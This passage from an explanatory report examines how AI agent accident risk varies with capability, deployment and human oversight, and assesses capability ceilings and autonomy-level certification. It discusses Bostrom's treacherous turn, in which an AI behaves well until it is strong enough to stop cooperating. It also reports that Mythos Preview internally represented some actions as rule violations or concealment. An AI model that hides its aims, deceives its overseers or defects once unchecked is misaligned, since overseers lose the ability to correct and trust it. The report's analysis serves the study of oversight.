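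The rise in turn length was also smooth across model releases. If ability alone determined how long people left the agent working, turn length should have jumped whenever a better model came out and stayed flat in between. Anthropic concludes that other things contributed, including users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product. But the jumps could have been smoothed out even if ability were the underlying cause, because users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do and the published curve is a seven-day average. Still, people can extend an agent's autonomy without any change in the model, so accident risk could rise while every capability score stays the same.

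Experience has a similar effect. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any individual action in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so they were still watching. These figures cannot show whether watching catches as many errors as approving each action. They also cannot show that better models receive more freedom, because they compare people with different amounts of experience.

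The closest evidence for that comes from Anthropic's staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Fewer interventions could mean that the agent needed less correction or that people paid less attention, and probably both happened to some extent.

A person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of the sampled tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but only 67 percent of those on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Agents also make more mistakes on harder tasks, at least on GAIA, so human involvement seems to be lowest where p is highest. Some of the calls without a person involved had other safeguards,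 such as restricted permissions.

The figures on stakes are more comforting. Only 0.8 percent of the actions, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, appeared to be irreversible. These include actions such as sending an email to a customer, and most are presumably harmless. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can often test the work before they release it. But Anthropic expects agents to spread into fields with higher stakes, which would raise L even if models stopped improving.

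Anthropic also argues that models could already handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas the longest turns in practice lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that METR's figure measures how long a task takes a person, while the other measures how long the agent runs. If the overhang exists, exposure could grow a lot with the models people already have.

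### How the factors could combine

The expected loss could fall and then rise, as in this example with illustrative figures. Model B errs less often than model A, and customers use it in the same way. Model C errs less often still, so customers have it take five times as many actions, check it less and connect it to more valuable systems.

| | Actions (N) | Error rate (p) | Catch rate (q) | Loss per missed error (L) | Expected loss (R) |
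|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,000 | 4% | 50% | $100 | $2,000 |
| Model B | 1,000 | 1% | 50% | $100 | $500 |
| Model C | 5,000 | 0.5% | 30% | $400 | $7,000 |

This risk is non-monotone, meaning it rises over some ranges of capability and falls over others. Model C's abilities did not make the rise inevitable, since the expected loss would have been $250 if customers had used it exactly as they used model B.

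The answer also depends on whether we measure total losses or losses per action. Model C loses $1.40 per action, which is more than model B's $0.50 but less than model A's $2. Model C has the highest total losses of the three, so a regulator concerned with total harm would consider it the worst, but a customer who replaced model A with it would lose less per action. The formula also leaves out the accidents that people would have caused if they had done the extra 4,000 actions themselves.

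The evidence makes the direction of these changes plausible, but their sizes are invented. If customers had doubled the number of actions and changed nothing else, model C's expected loss would have been $500, the same as model B's.

### Bostrom's turning point

The best-known argument that accident risk falls and then rises as AI grows more capable predates language-model agents. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a future in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgement by the controlling AI, so engineers build smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. People conclude, from good data, that smarter AI is safer.

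In Bostrom's scenario, a research group then tests a much more general system in a sealed environment, and it behaves better as its intelligence grows. Earlier warnings have often been wrong, large industries want the technology, and the test results are excellent, so the group releases the system, which causes a catastrophe. Bostrom sums up the pattern as "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous".

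A weak AI system with aims of its own has reason to cooperate, because people would stop it if it didn't. Once it is strong enough to prevail, it no longer has that reason and may stop cooperating. Nick Bostrom calls this change a treacherous turn. The system behaved well during testing because it was weak, so the tests could not have revealed what it would do later.

The harm in the second phase differs in kind from the harm in the first. Trucks crash because they misjudge the road, and better judgement fixes that. The released system causes harm without misjudging anything, because it does what it was aiming to do. Harm that a system pursues for its own ends falls outside the definition of an AI accident. Grey and Segerie use a similar definition, reserving "accident" for cases in which nobody realised what the consequences would be. Bostrom's argument therefore implies that total harm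 from AI will rise again, but gives no reason to think that accidents will.

One of his examples is harder to classify. Developers give an AI the goal of making the project's sponsor happy. At first it does this by being helpful and earning money, but once it is clever enough, it realises that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. This looks like an extreme form of overreach, because the system is still pursuing the goal its developers chose. It would be an accident under Amodei and colleagues' broader definition. Shah and colleagues would call it misalignment if the system knew that its developers did not want the result.

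The same classification problem already affects real incidents. When Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview during unwanted actions, they regularly found signs that the model represented its actions as rule violations or concealment, even when its written reasoning gave no hint of this. If such knowledge means an incident counts as misalignment rather than an accident, better tools for looking inside models could reduce the number of recorded accidents without preventing any harm.

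A late rise in accidents in the strict sense is still possible, but it must have a cause other than hidden aims, and trust could be enough. In Bostrom's story, people release the system because of its good safety record, and in the example of model C, customers loosen their controls for the same reason. Ordinary mistakes can then do more harm, regardless of the system's aims.

Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, assign risks to levels of ability in a way that resembles Bostrom's curve. They divide general AI into five levels: Emerging, Competent, Expert, Exceptional and Superhuman. They think that reaching the Expert level probably reduces the risk of "incorrect task execution", which the two levels below it introduce, but they expect economic disruption and job losses at that level. They place most worries about existential risk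 at the top two levels, where a system might deceive its operators to achieve a goal they had specified badly.

This is not independent support for Bostrom, because Morris and colleagues illustrate the risk at the top level with the same sort of misalignment thought experiment. They also offer the whole assignment as a judgement, without data on error rates. They write that greater capability "unlocks" more autonomous uses but does not determine them, so their claim about incorrect execution is best read as a claim about p. It does not settle how expected loss changes once people adopt those uses.

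### Why accident counts do not settle it

Driverless cars seem the obvious place to check the first half of Bostrom's curve, since companies record how far the cars travel. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 events that Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox reported from tests on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The rate of events per mile fell at Cruise and Pony AI and stayed about level at Zoox. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by roughly 2 percent a month, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change.

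These events were disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode, not crashes. A car that hands over control early may be avoiding an accident. The figures also track change over calendar time rather than against any measure of the cars' ability, so they don't show how accident rates change with capability.

They are more useful for showing why failures should be measured relative to use. Ranking the four companies by their total number of events gave a different order from ranking them by events per mile. Pan and colleagues decline to calculate failure rates from collections of AI incidents because hardly anyone records how many tasks, hours or tool calls the failures came from. This missing information matters a great deal when use is growing quickly. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reported that the share of projects on GitHub, a site for storing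 and sharing code, with activity by coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. If the number of databases deleted by agents doubled over the same period, the agents' error rate could still be unchanged.

Without measurements of how accident risk changes with capability, modellers have to assume a relationship. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of international agreements to restrain AI, makes hazard depend on how capable systems are, how fast capability is rising, and how much safety research people have done. In its calibration, three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, which a full-speed developer would cross in three months. Because the model assumes this late rise, it provides no evidence that real accident risk follows the same pattern. The other two factors are a useful reminder, though, that equally capable systems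 may not be equally dangerous. In the model, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

No study has tracked accident losses as models grew more capable while also recording how people used them. Researchers would have to run successive models in the same product with the same permissions, then observe what happened as customers changed the settings. Rabanser and colleagues did roughly the first step in a simulated airline, with no real financial losses. Anthropic observed real customers but could not see which actions caused harm or confirm that the financial trades in its sample took place. The companies that use the agents hold most of the records that would connect these two kinds of evidence.

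## If risk does not rise steadily with capability, can one capability limit still be safe?

A regulator can make a single capability ceiling safe by setting it low enough, provided the weakest systems are acceptable. Finding a ceiling that also permits every safe system is harder. If accident risk rises and then falls as systems improve, there may be no such ceiling.

Let r be the largest expected loss that the regulator will tolerate from one system over a fixed period. The acceptable set, A, contains every level of capability c at which the expected accident loss R is within that tolerance:

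A = {c : R(c) ≤ r}

R(c) is the loss from a system at capability level c when customers use it as they normally would. A ceiling sorts systems correctly only if the acceptable levels are exactly those up to some point.

If risk never falls as capability grows, the set has this shape, because any system weaker than an acceptable one carries no more risk. A gap appears only where risk climbs above r and later drops back. So, as long as the weakest systems are acceptable, one ceiling can fail only when risk is non-monotone. (If risk did nothing but fall, the regulator would want a floor instead, which is roughly what a driving test sets.)

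But non-monotone risk does not always cause this failure. If risk rises and then falls, it causes no problem as long as the peak stays below r. The three models in the earlier example had expected losses of $2,000, $500 and $7,000. With a tolerance of $10,000, all three are acceptable and the shape of the curve doesn't matter. With a tolerance of $1,000, only model B is acceptable, but any ceiling that permits it also permits the weaker model A, which has an expected loss of $2,000.

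### Four systems and one tolerance

All figures in this table are illustrative. The tolerance is $200,000. Customers expand their use of a system and loosen their controls when its errors become rarer, as they did with model C.

| System | Actions (N) | Error rate (p) | Catch rate (q) | Loss per missed error (L) | Expected loss (R) | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1,000 | 10% | 0.9 | $100 | $1,000 | Yes |
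| Middle | 100,000 | 2% | 0.5 | $1,000 | $1 million | No |
| Strong | 1 million | 0.01% | 0 | $1,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Very strong | 10 million | 0.001% | 0 | $100,000 | $10 million | No |

A capability limit set at the weak system is safe, but it excludes the strong system even though the strong system's risk is acceptable. A limit set at the strong system allows the middle one, whose expected loss is five times the tolerance. A limit set at the middle system allows that unsafe system and still excludes the strong one.

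Whether a single ceiling works depends on how much risk the regulator will tolerate, as well as on how risk changes with capability. A regulator who would accept only $50,000 could set the ceiling at the weak system without excluding any other acceptable system. One who would accept $2 million could set it at the strong system. A single ceiling fails here only for tolerances from $100,000 to just under $1 million.

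In principle, the regulator could permit weak and strong systems and forbid those in between. But this would give anyone with a system in the forbidden range a reason to make it more capable as fast as possible.

### Where the hump comes from

Now suppose that customers use every system exactly as they use the weak one, with 1,000 actions, a catch rate of 0.9 and a loss of $100 per missed error. The weak system's expected loss is still $1,000, but the middle system's falls to $200, the strong system's to $1 and the very strong system's to 10 cents. Expected loss now falls with each step up in capability, without the earlier hump or final rise.

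From the weak system to the middle one, the error rate falls by a factor of five, but N grows a hundredfold, the share of errors that oversight misses grows fivefold, and L grows tenfold. Those three increases alone would multiply the loss by 5,000, so with the lower error rate the loss rises a thousandfold. From the middle system to the strong one, the product of the same three factors grows only twentyfold while the error rate falls by a factor of 200, so the loss drops by 90 percent.

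The regulator can therefore make the middle system acceptable by limiting its use, without changing its abilities. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts its expected loss to $100,000, and so does cutting L from $1,000 to $100. After either change, every system up to the strong one is acceptable, so a capability ceiling set at the strong system classifies all four correctly.

In this model, the hump comes from deployment. This result assumes that p falls at every step, which the evidence supports mainly for ordinary rule-breaking. It also assumes that customers can choose L whatever the system's abilities, which isn't entirely true. A system too weak to write a working database command cannot delete a table, however much access it has, so some of the growth in L may come from ability itself. Customers can still hold L down by withholding access, at least while the system stays within its permissions.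 *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, similarly treats capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves.

### Learner drivers

Teenage drivers' crash risk follows a hump of this kind. In *Learning to Drive Safely*, Simons-Morton and Ehsani (2016) report that it is low during supervised practice, jumps when the teenager starts driving alone, and then declines. Teenagers learn the most in the first six months and the first 1,000 miles. *HazAPP*, the protocol for a trial of parent training, puts the overall fall in teenage crashes at 40 percent after 18 months of driving.

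New drivers are presumably no less skilled the day after they get a licence than the day before, but they no longer have someone beside them choosing easy roads and telling them to brake. In the formula, q drops suddenly while p keeps falling slowly.

Many places respond with graduated licensing, which requires a long supervised period and then restricts the conditions in which new drivers may drive alone. Simons-Morton and Ehsani call these the only policies with proven safety benefits for young novices. Extra training in handling the car, which is closer to a test of capability, has no such proven benefit. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the restrictions, from extra practice, and from teenagers driving less.

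### Why safer systems get riskier uses

The four-system table assumes that people expand deployment as errors become rarer. Economists call it *risk compensation* when people take more risks with something because it has become safer. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the example of aeroplanes. If nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, few people would die in crashes, because few people would fly. Similarly, the weak system in the table does so little damage, despite an error rate of 10 percent, because people make little use of it.

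*Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, turns the idea into a small model. An AI laboratory chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is, how widely it deploys the system, or both. Other people have already done an amount S of safety work. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), which falls as C grows and rises with S. If there is no catastrophe, the laboratory gets a benefit of C + k, where k measures how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. It therefore chooses C to maximise

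e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k. Every unit of safety work beyond k leads the laboratory to add a unit of C, and when k is positive the probability of survival falls.

The next table shows this calculation for k = 1, again with illustrative figures. It also shows what happens if C cannot go above 3.

| Safety work (S) | C without a cap | Chance of survival | C with a cap of 3 | Chance of survival |
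|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

Without a cap, more safety work never makes survival more likely. With one, more safety work first lowers the chance of survival and then raises it. According to the essay, this pattern is probably typical, because the benefits of taking more risk usually run out. For example, flying a plane recklessly would save passengers only a few minutes, so once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced crashes per flight.

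A regulator's cap could have the same effect as a natural limit. But C covers both capability and deployment, so the model supports capping either and cannot be used to determine which cap would work better.

The essay doesn't claim that risk compensation is strong in AI. Its author thinks compensation is usually only partial, because researchers generally find that safety measures have some effect, and because users take time to adjust. One commenter objected that compensation requires people to be holding back for fear of accidents, and that AI developers are not holding back much. The author mostly agreed about the present but expected more restraint, and so more compensation, as systems become more dangerous.

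The theory may fit customers who connect agents to live databases better than it fits laboratories, because many of these customers give an agent little autonomy until they trust it.

### When the person who decides does not bear the loss

In that model, a catastrophe harms the laboratory along with everyone else. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes what can happen when a developer bears only part of the harm. In what the paper calls the "dangerous valley", a system is safe enough for its developer to gain from releasing it, but not safe enough for society to gain.

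Suppose a developer would earn $500,000 from releasing a system and would bear a tenth of any accident losses, and that nobody else benefits. If the expected losses are $8 million, the developer's share is $800,000, so it does not release the system. If safety work cuts the expected losses to $2 million, the developer's share falls to $200,000. It then releases the system, and society is $1.5 million worse off. Release does more good than harm only if the expected losses are below $500,000.

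The valley is plotted against safety, not capability, so it becomes a hump in the curve of risk against capability only if more capable systems are also safer per action. Guest and colleagues' main remedy is a licensing system that lets regulators block particular deployments. Licensing decisions would depend on the expected harm from each release, which a capability ceiling can only approximate.

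Competition could have a similar effect. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* opens with a scenario in which a breakthrough lets every company make many of its systems safer at little cost, but several years later the systems they deploy may be just as risky as before.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, take this reasoning to an extreme. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Giving her chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further. Likewise, if AI is certain to fail eventually, and its failures get worse as it becomes more powerful, safety measures that postpone the first failure do harm.

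The argument is weak for ordinary accidents. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event that kills at least 10,000 people, and they focus on the first one. Losses from ordinary accidents add up over many small failures, so preventing some of them helps even if others follow. The premise that failures get worse is also a claim about L, which limits on stakes can reduce. Cappelen and colleagues call this reply "mitigation" and doubt it can succeed, partly because safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, but even a fallible backup lowers the average loss from deleted databases.

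### Why people may check better systems less

Risk compensation can also lower q. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models a reviewer who checks an AI system's output. The AI errs with probability p, and the reviewer's chance of catching an error depends on effort, which the employer can't see. The employer pays for correct results.

A reviewer's effort changes the result only when the AI has made an error, so the reward for checking shrinks as the error rate p falls. In a simple version, the catch rate equals effort e, the effort costs the reviewer e²/2, and each correct result earns the reviewer a bonus B. The reviewer then chooses e = pB. A 50 percent catch rate therefore requires a bonus of 5 units when the AI errs 10 percent of the time, and 5,000 units when it errs 0.01 percent of the time.

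Yin and colleagues prove that when payments rise in proportion to accuracy, the expected cost of keeping a reviewer attentive grows at least as fast as 1/p. More complex payment rules may slow this growth, but no rule based only on accuracy can stop it.

Their solution is to plant errors among the reviewer's tasks and pay a bonus for catching them. If a fraction ρ of tasks contain planted errors and the bonus is b, the reviewer in the simple version chooses e = ρb, whatever the AI's error rate. With an error planted in one task in 20, a bonus of 10 units keeps the catch rate at 50 percent. The fall in q is a rational response to the usual way of paying people, but an employer can avoid it.

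The result depends on reviewers knowing p and calculating what their effort is worth, but real users seem to consider more than that. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who use AI agents, found that they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Confidence could therefore lower q as systems improve, but people who notice that the stakes have risen may check more. In that respect, the table's zero catch rate for the very strong system, with $100,000 at risk on each missed error, is pessimistic.

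One participant became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Better systems will presumably give users fewer such reminders, so users may check less carefully. In one model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), people work at full effort until the AI reaches a certain reliability, then abruptly reduce their effort, and their output gets worse. If checking follows the same pattern, a small improvement in the system could sharply increase accident risk.

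### What one ceiling can still do

If the weakest systems are acceptable, a capability limit can be set low enough to be safe, but it gives up the benefit of the stronger systems it excludes. If each action in the four-system table is worth $1 to a customer, the strong system produces $1 million of benefit for $100,000 of expected loss, and a limit set at the weak system gives up the difference.

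Even a cautious capability ceiling is safe only while people keep using the weak system lightly. If customers cannot have the strong system, some may give its work to the weak one. With the weak system's other settings unchanged, the expected loss passes the tolerance at 200,000 actions and reaches $1 million at 1 million actions. A capability ceiling therefore needs a limit on use, or at least a good reason to think use will stay low.

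A ceiling between the strong and very strong systems is easier to defend. The last rise in the table also comes from deployment, since cutting L from $100,000 to $1,000 would lower the very strong system's loss to $100,000. But that cut works only if the system respects its limits, and Bostrom's treacherous turn concerns a system that stops respecting them once it is strong enough. This ceiling might be worth having to guard against that danger, even though it would do nothing about the middle system.

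The final limit could also apply to risk instead of capability. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a cap on the monthly chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI. In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. As in *Agreements Have a Clock*, safety research lowers the risk at each level of capability, so whether a given level exceeds the cap depends on the safety research already done.

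Without new safety knowledge, the most capable model in Gan's main scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Meeting the cap would require halving the danger 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work would take at least 17 months. The scenario allows 30 months for development, so the laboratory could not meet both the cap and the deadline if safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes. Nobody has measured that productivity, and Gan takes the figures from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, which publishes proposals for pacing AI development.

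Gan's model assumes that the danger of losing control rises with capability, so it supports a limit on the last rise but does not address the hump. Gan also takes from Bostrom a useful distinction between the danger of moving to a stronger model and the danger of using a model for another month. A pause removes the first danger while it lasts but not the second. Similarly, a ceiling that stopped progress at the middle system would leave society with an expected loss of $1 million in every period until someone changed how people used that system.

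There is still a case for rules that bind AI developers as well as their customers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it. Weak rules on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe, presumably because the creator then leaves more of the safety work to the specialist. Suitable standards for both improve safety and performance compared with regulating only one or neither.

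### If nobody knows the curve

A defender of capability ceilings could reply that regulators don't have a table like the one above. They don't know whether there is a hump in risk, where it starts or how high it goes, so it may seem wise to stop at a level of capability that people already have experience with.

Not knowing how risk changes with capability is a reason for caution, but it also makes a capability limit hard to set, because we cannot tell from a capability score whether risk will rise or fall with the next system. Limits on use can work with less information. At worst, every action is an error and oversight catches none of them, so the expected loss cannot exceed N × L, the number of actions allowed times the largest possible loss from one action. If an agent may take at most 1,000 actions, and no single action can cost more than $200, the loss stays within $200,000 however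 badly the system performs.

That guarantee is restrictive. For 1 million actions, it would limit the loss from each one to 20 cents. If tests convinced the regulator that the error rate was no higher than 2 percent, the limit on the average loss per error could rise to $10. Measuring p is therefore useful even when the rule limits use, because it shows how far the regulator can relax the rule.

Another response to ignorance is to limit the speed of change. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a company that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. They prove that a regulator who doesn't know what the company will learn gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the company may scale up in each period and moving the cap as evidence arrives.

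The proof assumes that the technology is either good or bad, so that increasing its scale always adds benefit or always adds harm. A technology that is dangerous at middling capability but acceptable at high capability fits neither case. The assumption fits the number of actions better, because more actions always increase the expected loss when everything else is fixed. The result therefore supports slowing the spread of each system more strongly than it supports slowing the growth of capability.

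Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also find that society should adopt a risky technology gradually while it learns about the dangers. In their model of an economy with many sectors, a rule that treats all sectors alike helps but is generally not enough when firms ignore some of the harm they cause. A capability ceiling treats all sectors alike, so it would have the same weakness.

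### Building the middle system without releasing it

A developer could also build the middle system, keep it from customers, and go on to build the strong one. If the developer gave the middle system only the weak system's workload and settings, the expected loss would be $200. Developers could therefore get past the hump to the acceptable system beyond it, but a ceiling on what they may build would stop them. Keeping a system inside a laboratory is not completely safe, as OpenAI's accident with Hugging Face showed, but it usually keeps N small and makes close oversight easier.

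However, the strong system's low error rate may depend on experience with the middle one. When many people use a system for real work, developers find rare errors and can fix them. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) credits Gans (2024) with introducing this kind of learning into models of technology regulation, where it happens only if people adopt the technology. If a developer skips the middle system and the strong system's error rate turns out to be 0.1 percent instead of 0.01 percent, the strong system's expected loss is $1 million, the same as the middle system's.

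A restricted release can provide some of that experience. Suppose the developer lets the middle system take 10,000 actions, oversight catches 90% of harmful errors, and each missed error causes a $1,000 loss. The developer can expect 200 harmful errors to study. Oversight would be expected to stop 180 of them, and the other 20 would bring the expected loss to $20,000, a tenth of the tolerance. The developer learns less than it would from 100,000 actions, and errors that occur once in a million actions will probably stay hidden.

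Graduated driver licensing suggests a risk in restrictions that people can wait out. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* reports that strong programmes are linked to fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds, but that some studies also link them to more fatal crashes among 18-year-olds. Most American states apply the restrictions only to new drivers under 18, and some experts suspect that teenagers delay getting a licence to avoid them. Those drivers would then start at 18 with less practice and no restrictions. Customers who had to wait for the strong system could likewise start with a million actions to hand over and little experience of checking an agent's work.

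## How do frameworks based on levels of autonomy set oversight?

Frameworks based on levels of autonomy sort systems by how much a person is involved while the system works, and give that person a different job at each level. At the lowest level, the person makes every decision and the system helps on request. At the highest, the person can only watch or switch the system off. A customer could start an agent at a low level and move it up with experience, much as graduated licensing does with drivers. The level determines when someone can catch an error, but not how many they will catch.

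The idea of levels of autonomy comes from remote-controlled machinery. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale of ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people and computers could share control of undersea vehicles. The Society of Automotive Engineers later defined six levels for cars. Scales for AI agents have multiplied since, and their levels do not correspond. For example, the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 of the autonomy scale that Morris and colleagues published alongside their levels of ability, but the user is the consultant at level 3 of the scale described next. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe a four-level scale from the OECD, in which systems only recommend, act if a person approves, act unless a person stops them, or act alone.

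### One task at five levels

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats deployment autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. It also separates autonomy from "agency", which depends largely on the agent's tools and so resembles permissions. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background without supervision.

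To isolate autonomy, Feng and colleagues change only the user's role in their main example. The same model works on the same computer, where it can browse the web, run code and write documents. The user always asks for help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans and does the research with the agent's help. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a browser, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and completes lines of code when the user starts to chart data. It acts only when the user calls on it or accepts a suggestion.

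At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits before dividing up the work. The agent reads and summarises reports, while the user handles the hypotheses and data analysis. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to skip the article. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over its part of the work.

The user becomes a *consultant* at level 3. The agent leads, but it still shows the user its plan and asks which areas of the literature to explore and whether its references look reliable. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over or edit its work directly.

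At level 4 the user is an *approver*, who says in advance which actions need permission, such as anything that involves a login. The agent shows its plan without waiting for comments, chooses its own datasets, and returns to the user only when it needs a password or a signature. Before writing the report, it proposes a bulleted format and asks for a yes or no, whereas a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants.

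At level 5, the user is an *observer*. The agent does the whole job and works around any obstacles. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, but can't give the agent any further input.

If an agent invents a reference while writing a report, a user at level 2 may see it appear and step in. At level 3 the agent asks the user about its references, so the user still has a good chance of catching the error. At level 4 the invented reference probably reaches the finished report, unless the user included references in the list of things to approve. Each higher level removes a chance to notice the error, which tends to lower the catch rate q.

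Feng and colleagues suggest level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions. They think level 5 can suit closed environments, or material so complex that a person's interventions would make the result worse. They leave open how a level 4 agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. An agent that mistakes a consequential action for a minor one will not ask for approval.

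### The levels of real products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Chat assistants mostly operated at levels 1 to 3, and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. After sending a request to Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, the user had little opportunity to steer it until it finished. On platforms where businesses build their own agents, the builder works closely with the software, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5. An incoming email can start it without human involvement.

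Many products do not have a single level of autonomy. ChatGPT can answer a question (level 1) or act on websites (level 4) through the same interface, and Staufer and colleagues worry that users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences. HubSpot's agent builder requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval.

Four of the 30 agents had no documented way for a user to stop them, not even the off switch found at level 5. Some may have had an undocumented one, because Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents' behaviour.

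These levels describe what products do, so somebody has to attach requirements to them to set oversight. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts the same five levels and calls for more rigorous controls at the higher ones. Feng and colleagues propose an outside check.

### Certificates for autonomy

An *autonomy certificate* would state the highest level at which a particular agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company.

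The developer would first give the certificate issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The autonomy case is modelled on the safety case, an argument that a system is safe in a given setting. The issuer would then run private tests to see whether the agent behaves as the developer says. If it does, the issuer would grant a certificate for that level; otherwise, the developer would have to revise the agent or the case and submit again.

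A change in an agent's specifications or environment can invalidate its certificate. Feng and colleagues give the example of adding a tool that can alter a database, which creates new situations where the agent might need approval. Moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard would also require renewal, though the issuer could speed up the process for minor changes.

Renewal looks like the weak point, because the developer holds the certificate but customers often choose the tools and the setting. Twenty of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Customers can therefore make such changes without involving the developer, and may not realise that they have made one. For example, a certificate for Replit's agent that assumed a separate test database would not have fitted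 Lemkin's project, and nobody at SaaStr would have known.

A certificate also does not guarantee that a person is involved. Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. If one agent approves another's actions, a level 4 certificate is therefore compatible with no human oversight. Feng and colleagues also want agents to be able to read one another's certificates, partly so that developers can combine agents sensibly. A group made up only of level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it.

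### Testing how much help an agent needs

An issuer would need a way to measure autonomy. Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent attempts a set of tasks while a user, who may be a person or another AI, is on standby.

In the first round of testing, the user gives the agent no help. If the agent reaches a chosen success threshold, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, the user approves or rejects its actions in the next round, as at level 4. If it falls short again, the user offers advice, as at level 3. Help increases each round until the agent reaches the threshold, and the user's log of what they did determines the level. Rating an agent at level 1 could take five rounds, so testers may start at the level they expect and adjust. Feng and colleagues have not tested the method.

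Because this method assigns the level by the least help an agent needs, a more capable agent can get a higher level. As an illustration, suppose the required success rate, T, is 90 percent. An agent completes 70 percent of the tasks alone, 80 percent with approvals and 93 percent with advice, so it gets level 3. If the developer then swaps in a better model that completes 92 percent alone, the agent moves to level 5, even though its prompts, permissions and approval steps haven't changed. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability.

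The test does detect some design decisions. If the software forces an agent to wait for approval before certain steps, the agent will stall in the first round and cannot score level 5. But an agent that tends to check with its user, and continues when nobody answers, may score the same as one that never asks.

The opposite mistake is worse for safety. A weak agent that never asks for help may reach T only when the user does most of the planning, so it gets level 1. In real use, it would run commands on its own and get many of them wrong. The low score describes how much supervision the agent should have, but somebody could easily think it describes how much the agent will seek. The threshold also measures success, and Qu and colleagues found with coding benchmarks that an agent can do damage while completing a task.

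The assisted evaluation makes more sense as a test of competence, showing the highest level at which an agent could do the work. An issuer would need a separate test of restraint, which might give the agent tasks with steps that require approval and count how often it stops. Feng and colleagues come close to this when they write that evaluations should measure the involvement an agent *requests*, but their procedure measures the involvement it needs.

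Autonomy is often confused with capability. Lassiter and Bent find that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. One alternative in their survey is the human intervention rate, which is how often a supervisor has to approve, reverse or correct a system's actions. This rate has the advantage of being measured during actual supervision, but a low rate is as hard to interpret as the drop in interventions by Anthropic's staff.

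### When approval takes one click

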